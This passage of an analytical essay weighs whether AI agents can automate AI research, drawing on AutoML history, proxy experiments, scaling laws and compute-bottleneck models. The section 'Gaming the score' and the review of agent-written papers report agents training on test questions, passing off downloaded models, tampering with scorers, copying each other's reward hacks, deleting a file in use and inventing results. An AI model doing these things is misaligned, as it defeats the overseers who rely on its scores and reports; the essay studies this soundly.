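- **Sequential sampling** asks for 20 programs, then asks for 20 more while showing the model three randomly chosen programs from the last round that ran successfully. It starts afresh after ten rounds.

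Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six, with two ties in each count. ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery brought no clear advantage, though the exact counts could easily change because cost limited it to one run per problem. All three methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve's published result on one problem, which was to arrange as many spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had managed 593, while the best of the three reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

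Gideoni and colleagues then changed the search space for one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality. This problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which breaks the function down into waves. The aim is to push an upper bound on a constant as low as possible. In the original formulation, every candidate was a sum of four fixed curves, and the programs looked for the best weights. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the test lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight curves and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

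Shrinking the space had the opposite effect. When the team limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods got stuck at a total of 2.514, compared with about 2.64 without the limit. Gideoni and colleagues also point to a similar finding in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. A good formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could decide whether the system found a better bound or got stuck.

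Hints also made ShinkaEvolve more reliable. It found its best known circle packing in all three runs with expert advice in the prompt, compared with one of three runs without the advice.

People came up with the better formulation of the uncertainty inequality, but the systems had no chance to because they could not change that part of the setup. Using more curves is a fairly obvious idea, and a good model might well suggest it if asked. The experiment therefore shows how much the choice of search space matters, but it doesn't show that only people can make that choice.

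In another test, the problem was the scoring. Gideoni and colleagues compared methods for designing agent scaffolds, programs that organize several calls to a language model to answer a question. Each method picked the scaffold that scored best over three passes through the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 2025 questions, accuracy dropped by more than 10%. All of these scaffolds did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

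When the team scored the chosen scaffolds ten times, the scaffolds were less accurate than they had first seemed, even on the 2024 questions, because they had been chosen largely on lucky scores. After the team added a second, more thorough test for the most promising candidates, plain sampling found a scaffold about as good as a vote over ten answers. A bigger search space makes lucky selections more likely, because more candidates can score well by chance.

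The simple methods also did well in the two remaining tests. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours for each. Plain sampling beat AIDE on only two. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems from programming contests.

The search method can still make a difference. Assumpção and colleagues compared their own system, CodeEvolve, with ShinkaEvolve and another evolutionary system under matched conditions. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems, and its components worked best in combination. But the comparison held each problem's formulation fixed, so it is not evidence against the finding that a better formulation can matter more.

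### What agents may write and what they do write

Agents can in principle write anything within the code they are allowed to change. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines what they write in practice. The study recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on mathematical and programming-contest problems, and used a language model to sort every edit into one or more of nine types.

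Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit. Edits to a program's architecture were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times those of other edits. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines an earlier edit had deleted.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems and adjusted only their numerical settings, using 24 trials of Bayesian optimization. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score from the whole run. The rest of those runs therefore achieved little that conventional tuning could not. But the tuning required an existing program, which the language model had written.

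Agents sometimes produce new structure that works. While looking for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaEvolve made extensive changes to a search program's optimizer, initial weights and loss function in 15 rounds of edits. One result was a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that needs fewer multiplications than the method that had been the best known since 1969. Gideoni and colleagues note that people helped here too, with the AlphaEvolve team occasionally adding its own ideas to the code.

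Language-model agents are largely free of the narrow set of options that limited NASNet. To the extent that this limit explains why AutoML disappointed, AutoML's record should not count against agents. Agents still tend to tune, though better models may stop doing so. These studies tested models from 2025 and early 2026, mostly on tasks other than AI research, so they are weak evidence about how much today's best agents tune.

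In all of these systems, people still chose the problem, how results were scored, and which parts of the code or configuration could change. Some of those limits would be easy to lift. For example, someone running autoresearch could let the agent edit the training data. Letting the agent control the scoring is much riskier, because it could then raise its score without improving anything.

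## Who decides what counts as better

The evaluator in an automated search scores each candidate, but somebody first has to decide what the score should reward. In full, deciding what counts as better takes three jobs:

- judging which question is worth asking, such as whether to look for better image networks at all
- setting the goal, such as higher accuracy on CIFAR-10
- scoring each result against that goal

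AutoML didn't take over any of these three jobs in any meaningful sense. Zoph and Le chose the question, the dataset and the scoring rule, including the decision to cube the accuracy. The computer calculated each score, but it would have applied a bad rule in the same way. If this helps explain why AutoML changed so little, forecasters need to know how many of the three jobs agents can do.

### Beating researchers at a fixed goal

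Agents do best when people have already set the goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

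Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent read what the others had tried, wrote up a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

The evaluator ran three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each one it calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

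$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{original score}}$$

It then combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not win by ignoring a benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions.

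For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

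That comparison favors the agents. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so its score was partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A single round of feedback might have fixed some of those ideas. Chen and colleagues also don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

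They also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. So once the goal was fixed, human guidance on how to reach it added nothing measurable. But the choice of goal mattered, because when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

### Training a model for one test

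Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which appears to be the harder of the two tests Clark cites, measures whether agents can do this on their own. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one GPU. In March 2026 the best agent scored 23.2%, less than half the score of the versions that the base models' own developers had post-trained.

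Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives newer results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The best general-purpose agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and raised the model's overall score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from March because they cover only one base model.

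| What the benchmark tests | GPT-5.6 Sol's version | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| Grade-school math | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Writing short programs | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Health conversations | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition math | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Open-ended requests | 13.6% | 49.2% |

The agent beat the official version on function calls and came close on science and health. On open-ended requests it was far behind.

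The agent and Qwen's developers also had different tasks, which the overall scores don't show. The agent trained for one benchmark at a time, so its total combines the results of seven specialized models. Qwen's developers got all seven scores from a single model, which is harder, but they were not limited to ten hours on one GPU.

### Many measures at once

Lambert's main objection to such tests is that a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He writes in Interconnects that agents will do well at raising single scores, but that the best researchers balance many scores, which is a very different skill. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also points out that people do not always find a higher-scoring model more useful.

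Chen and colleagues offer a partial answer, because their agents had to improve their scores on several benchmarks at once. In another experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. The evaluator scored all ten failures jointly and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

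Agents can therefore handle ten measures once somebody has combined them into one score. Deciding how to combine them is harder. Suppose a new version of a model gains three points on coding and loses one on writing. Whether that is an improvement depends on who will use it and for what. A formula can settle the question, but only because a person chose the formula. A company building a leading model faces such trade-offs across far more than ten abilities, some of which have no good benchmark. Lambert's objection is weak if it means that agents can't optimize several things together, but much stronger if it means that people still have to define "better" for the model as a whole.

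### When agents pick the question and the goal

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom. They named an area of computer science, such as computer vision or operating systems, and supplied short general guidelines. The agent had to find a question, write down what would confirm or refute its hypothesis, run the experiments and write a paper. Three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, each covered 13 areas three times, producing 117 papers at about $9 apiece.

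An automated reviewer from Stanford, which reads only the manuscript, gave the Claude agent's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues also had it score 200 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Those papers averaged 5.42 after adjustment for the conference's acceptance rate.

But the reviewer could barely distinguish good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers had scored the accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, while the automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. Judging by its written comments, it would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected.

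When Zhang and colleagues had the three agents review every paper again with access to the code and logs, average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The team also inspected all the papers and found results or settings that did not match the actual experiments in 5% of those by the GPT agent, 31% of those by the Claude agent and 77% of those by the Kimi agent. Many others rested on too little evidence, such as one small dataset. The team concluded that none of the 117 papers would get into a top conference. The models date from early 2026, and the team knew that agents had written the papers. This may have made it stricter, although mismatches with the logs can be checked objectively.

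Another group's automated reviewer did better. It predicted conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for people, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would score 50%. By the same measure, the Stanford reviewer scored (76 + 48)/2, or 62%.

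So the Stanford reviewer was not much worse than people, although the human figure comes from a different conference. Predicting a conference's decisions is hard for everyone because reviewers often disagree. The larger problem is that neither a person nor a machine can tell from the manuscript alone whether a result is invented. Human authors seldom make up results, so conferences can usually rely on the manuscript. When agents write the papers, reviewers have to check the experiments too, and Zhang and colleagues found that even the automated reviewers with access to the code were too generous.

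Some errors would survive that check too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents that don't intend to deceive anyone could still produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. There is no equivalent of a mathematical proof checker for a claim that a future AI system will be safe.

### Choosing what to work on

A researcher's "taste" is the ability to tell which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experts do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test uses only judgments that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed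 by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' favorite in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick it in 77%. Most models did about as well as a coin flip, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest agents at the time. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even 60% is weak evidence of any skill.

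Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, well below chance. Baig and colleagues suggest that on such pairs models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question it was given.

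The human standard is shaky too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues from the other pair only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to the clearest cases. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whether the experts' favorites would have led to better research.

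*IdeaTaste* (2026) judges proposals by what researchers went on to do instead of relying on opinions. Agents read the literature of four fields up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers those fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers much less closely than those papers matched each other. The agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers used. But this method penalizes an excellent idea that nobody else had, so it measures how typical an agent's taste is more than how good it is.

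Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a more favorable result. The company reviewed sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments at which the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

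These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that models have better judgment than researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and reports in a footnote a second test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. In that test, the models won only about 20% of the time.

The two results together give a rough idea of what would happen if the model made every decision. Let *q* be the share of moments at which the researcher is about to go wrong, and assume that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. The model then wins more than half of all comparisons only if

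$$0.64q+0.20(1-q)>0.5$$

which requires *q* to be above about 68%. Few researchers go wrong at two out of three decisions. The model could still be valuable as a second opinion, particularly if it can recognize when a session is going off course. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months also matters more for a forecast than either number does, although a Claude model did the judging and may favor suggestions like its own.

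Choosing the next step in an investigation is also easier than choosing what to investigate. *TASTE* comes closer to testing the harder choice, and models did worse on it. Anthropic itself lists choosing which problems matter among the things people still do better.

### How much agents can do with human goals

A forecaster could accept all of this and still expect agents to speed up AI research enormously. Much of the field already works to improve things it can measure, including prediction error, training speed and benchmark scores. Anthropic agrees with Clark, who co-wrote its article, that most progress is routine engineering. The company argues that even if Claude never develops good taste, researchers could spend their time setting directions while agents do the rest.

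Its best example is an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the score, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

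AutoML also optimized scores that people had chosen, and it didn't transform the field, so having a score is not enough to do that. But agents can optimize more of the work against a score than AutoML could. AutoML mostly adjusted architectures and training settings, while agents have raised scores by changing training data, alignment methods and, in the case of AlphaEvolve, the code that runs data centers. Language models can also grade work that no simple formula can score, as they do for free-form answers in some of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks. This widens the range of goals that automated search can optimize for, as long as the grader is reliable.

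Agents therefore depend on human goals, as AutoML does, but this dependence limits them less. That fits a forecast of much faster research under human direction better than it fits Clark's forecast of research with no people involved.

### Gaming the score

A score is a stand-in for what people want, and an automated search favors whatever raises it. The harder agents search, the more likely they are to find ways to raise the score without achieving the goal. This was a smaller problem for AutoML. A controller that could only choose layers might find a network that did well on the validation images by luck, but it could not access the images. An agent that writes and runs code can often access the data used to score it. On *PostTrainBench*, some agents trained their models on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own.

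Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent reran the same method for another chance at a better score. If identical runs differ with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

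OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Faisal also gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, and the range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter in a search, because the search keeps changes that raise the score, whether or not they are real improvements. About 20 of the 700 changes that Karpathy's agent tried were improvements. Suppose an agent with the same success rate also cheated in 0.8% of its attempts, and every cheat raised the score. It would produce about six fake improvements alongside the 20 real ones, or more than a fifth of the total. At a rate of 8%, it would produce 56, and nearly three quarters of the apparent improvements would be fake. Rates on research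 tasks may differ from Gray Swan's.

Cheating can also spread when agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

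Good defenses can keep this under control, at least for now. Chen and colleagues' agents also shared a forum, but they never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code before each run. Only one of the 39 cheats reached the top three for its failure, and that one was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring.

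## Whether small experiments predict large ones

An automated search needs many scores, so each test has to use little compute, and the test that researchers care about usually uses too much. *NASTransfer* (Panda, Merler and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a search method that took 96 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 would take one GPU about 19 years on ImageNet-22K, a collection of 14 million pictures.

Research agents have the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can do a full-size training run to test every idea an agent has. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million GPU-hours, or 3,500 years on one GPU.

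AutoML and research agents therefore both rely on proxies, which are cheaper stand-ins for the real test. The main kinds are:

- a smaller model, with fewer layers or fewer filters per layer
- less data, such as a sample of the images, lower-resolution copies or a different, smaller dataset
- shorter training, as in autoresearch's five-minute runs
- weights shared among the candidates, as in ENAS
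- an easier measurement, such as the probability a language model gives to the right answer instead of how often it answers correctly

### What a proxy has to get right

A proxy doesn't have to predict the true score. A small network can be far less accurate than a large one and still be a good guide, as long as it puts the candidates in the right order. Researchers measure this with a rank correlation, most often Spearman's:

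$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Here *K* is the number of candidates and $d_i$ is the difference between candidate *i*'s rank on the proxy and its rank on the real test. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Suppose the real test ranks five networks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the proxy ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the networks differ in rank by 1, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

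This proxy ranks the wrong candidate first, even though that figure sounds high. The loss in true score from such mistakes is easier to see with many candidates. Suppose proxy scores and true scores both follow a bell curve, with an ordinary correlation of *r* between them, and measure both in standard deviations above the average. The candidate with the highest proxy score then has an expected true score of *r* times its expected proxy score.

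Suppose proxy scores and true scores are normally distributed, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and have correlation *r*. The best of 100 candidates will score about 2.5 on the proxy, but if *r* is 0.5, its true score will average only about 1.25. Testing 10,000 candidates raises that average to about 1.9, while keeping the 100 candidates and raising *r* to 0.8 gives 2.0. A better proxy can therefore raise the true score more than testing a hundred times as many candidates. This matters for agents because adding agents mostly adds candidates.

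### Proxies in architecture search

In *EcoNAS*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured which proxies preserve the ranking of candidate networks. They drew 50 image networks at random and compared their ranking after full training on CIFAR-10 with their rankings under 200 settings that required less compute. These settings combined fewer filters, lower image resolution, fewer training images and shorter training.

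Longer training and more images made the ranking more reliable. For the same amount of training, using all the images worked better than using half of them for twice as many passes. Lowering the resolution usually made the ranking less reliable, but using fewer filters usually made it more reliable, even though both reduced the compute needed for training. Zhou and colleagues suspect that networks with more filters had overfit their training data, which distorted the ranking.

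The proxies used in two of the best-known searches, NASNet and the evolutionary search AmoebaNet, ranked candidates less consistently than the better settings did. NASNet's designers had trained each candidate for only 20 passes over the data. Zhou and colleagues then ran their own search with 8 filters in the first cell instead of 36 and images of 8 × 8 pixels instead of 32 × 32, which cut the computation per pass about 256-fold. They trained the most promising candidates for longer. The search found networks comparable to AmoebaNet's in 8 GPU-days instead of 3,150, so some of the computation used in AutoML was due to poorly chosen proxies.

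NASNet's design was found on CIFAR-10 and also worked on ImageNet. Panda and colleagues compared four search methods that used the same set of operations. On ImageNet-22K, designs found on CIFAR-10 did about as well on average as designs found on samples of ImageNet-22K.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because architectures drawn at random from the same search space also did well on the large datasets. If most candidates in that space are decent, people will usually get one that transfers, however they choose it. The four search methods also performed similarly on CIFAR-10 but differed significantly on ImageNet-1K, the standard version with 1,000 categories. So CIFAR-10 was enough to find a design that worked, but not to tell which method would find the best one.

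A larger model can also change the order. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures at several sizes. One was the Evolved Transformer, which Google researchers had found with AutoML in 2019. These are its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, next to those of the ordinary transformer:

| Size | Weights | Evolved Transformer | Ordinary transformer |
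|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16–19 million | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| Small | 60–79 million | 66.2 | 65.3 |
| Base | 218–223 million | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| Large | 0.7–1.0 billion | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| XL | 2.2–2.9 billion | 78.3 | 81.5 |

On SuperGLUE, the searched design was slightly ahead of the ordinary transformer at the two smallest sizes and behind at the other three, so anyone who had compared them only at the smallest sizes would have picked the wrong one. The lead at those sizes is small enough to be noise, however, and on a reading-comprehension test the searched design was behind at every size. Across all ten architectures, the ordinary transformer gained the most from added compute, although it was not the best at every size.

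### Gains that appear only at scale

One widely used estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They trained small models with improvements removed and measured how much more compute the models needed. The improvements they tested together accounted for less than a factor of 10, or less than 100 with rough allowances for others, such as better data.

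They attribute the gap to some improvements that help more at larger scales. The main one is the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to transformers. In their smallest comparisons, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same error. The factor was 29 at a lower error, and they estimate a factor of 77 at the amounts of compute in use in 2017.

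For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 352 from the switch to transformers, 3.7 from a better balance between model size and amount of data, and 2.6 from everything else, for a total of 3,360 after rounding. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best compared using logarithms. By that measure, the first two factors, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total gain.

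So a small experiment would have greatly underestimated the transformer, but it would not have led researchers to reject it, because the transformer was already about eight times more efficient at the smallest scale. A small experiment can rank methods correctly even if it gets the size of a gain wrong.

Small experiments were a worse guide to the balance between model size and data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally. The two recipes perform about the same at the model sizes OpenAI had tested but diverge at larger ones. Later studies attributed the human experts' mistake partly to the small size of the models they had tested.

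Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might even hurt small models but help large ones, so researchers who tested only small models would discard them.

The study is weakest in its figures for 2023, which are long extrapolations from models with at most 29 million weights. Epoch AI's reply, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, agrees that scale matters but describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". It also points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

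Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests in another reply, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, that the study may understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2, but other studies found that it grows with compute, and one of them put it at 7 for a large training run. Forethought also argues that large experiments make good ideas easier to recognize. For example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. On that view, more compute partly makes up for a lack of research taste.

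Some gains instead shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that certain new optimizers made training 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the usual one did for models below a billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. An agent that tested optimizers on small models would tend to count many gains like these as successes.

Training data may be easier to test at a small scale. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the choice of data generally affected small and large models in similar ways, even when the large ones used 175 times as much compute. The match sometimes broke down when the gap in compute was much larger. If Patel and Han are right in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, data is also the source of most pretraining progress. But Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small models and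 hurt models trained with enough compute.

### Moving ideas up through larger tests

AI companies deal with unreliable proxies by testing ideas in stages. They try many ideas on small models, try the best of those on larger ones, and continue until a few are ready for the next big training run.

The earlier example shows why this works. With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, choosing by the proxy alone gives an expected true score of about 1.25. If researchers use the proxy only to choose ten finalists, then give all ten the real test and keep the best, the expected true score rises to about 2.2. Giving all 100 the real test would raise it to 2.5 but require ten times as many full-size tests.

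For the largest models even ten full tests are too many, so researchers extrapolate. They train models of several sizes and fit a curve, called a scaling law, such as

$$L(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+L_{\min}$$

where *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *C* is the training compute and $L_{\min}$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The small runs determine *A*, $\alpha$ and $L_{\min}$. A candidate with a larger $\alpha$ improves faster with compute, so it can start behind and end up ahead. A comparison at one size can't reveal that.

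In practice, scaling curves are harder to use than this suggests. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 datasets. By comparing only the models with 150 million weights, they correctly predicted about 80% of the time which of two datasets would be better for a model with a billion weights, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried was more accurate for the same compute. Fitting a curve takes several runs per dataset, and small errors in the fit grow when researchers extend the curve to larger models.

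A billion weights is also tiny by the standards of leading models. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found only 13 that involved training models with more than two billion weights. It is mostly large companies that know how far such curves hold, from their own training runs.

### How much agents can add if compute is limited

Testing in stages saves compute, but it still ends in large experiments. One of the main arguments against very fast AI progress is that if good ideas need testing near full scale, compute limits the number of tests, and after some point extra agents only wait for results. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

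*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee, providing 900 times as much labor. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit.

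The interviewees also saw ways to do more with the same compute. Agents could avoid subtle bugs, stop hopeless experiments early and work on things that need little compute, such as better prompts. Some expected this to save a lot of compute, and others only a little. One warned that many small experiments can't always replace a large one, since training a model on human feedback might do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-4. These are guesses made in March 2024, when agents were much weaker, by five people from the interviewers' own networks.

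Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to research compute *K* and labor *H*, which together produce research effort *F*:

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

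The dispute is about whether $\sigma$ is above or below 1. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight on compute. Suppose $\gamma$ is one half, compute *K* and labor *H* both start at 1, and agents raise *H* to 900 while *K* stays fixed. If $\sigma$ is 2, research effort rises about 240-fold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, and even unlimited labor could not more than double it.

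Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$, which measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the more a company shifted toward compute in response, the higher the implied $\sigma$. Their estimate was 2.58, so compute would not be a hard limit.

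They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments near the size of the leading models, and not just compute. The number of such experiments is

$$x\times\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{compute to train a leading model}}$$

where *x* reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, *x* is 1,000. Computation became cheaper, but leading models grew so fast that each near-full-size experiment became *more* expensive relative to wages. In this version the estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

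The same 27 company-years of data therefore support both extremes, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They point out that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it holds the number of large experiments constant. A forecaster should probably treat the two results as a description of the disagreement, not as evidence for either side.

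Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that progress could accelerate even with fixed compute, partly because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. In Whitfill and Wu's second version this doesn't help, because the same algorithms also improve the leading models, which the experiments have to keep up with. But a company could stop making its largest model bigger for a while and run many more experiments near that size, giving up some of the benefits of scale for faster research.

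Past innovations offer some evidence that useful AI research can be done with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have come from experiments that used no more compute than the training of GPT-2. The transformer needed only one machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training runs, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, so nobody had to check whether the results would change at scale.

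Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of confirming that ideas hold up in large models. They show that good ideas can begin with small experiments, but not that researchers could have told them from bad ones with little compute. Newer models of AI progress haven't settled the matter either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves limits on experiment compute to future research.

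### Whether agents can choose better proxies

If agents extrapolate from small runs only as well as people do, *x* and the limit stay the same. If they extrapolate better, *x* changes and the same compute allows more useful experiments.

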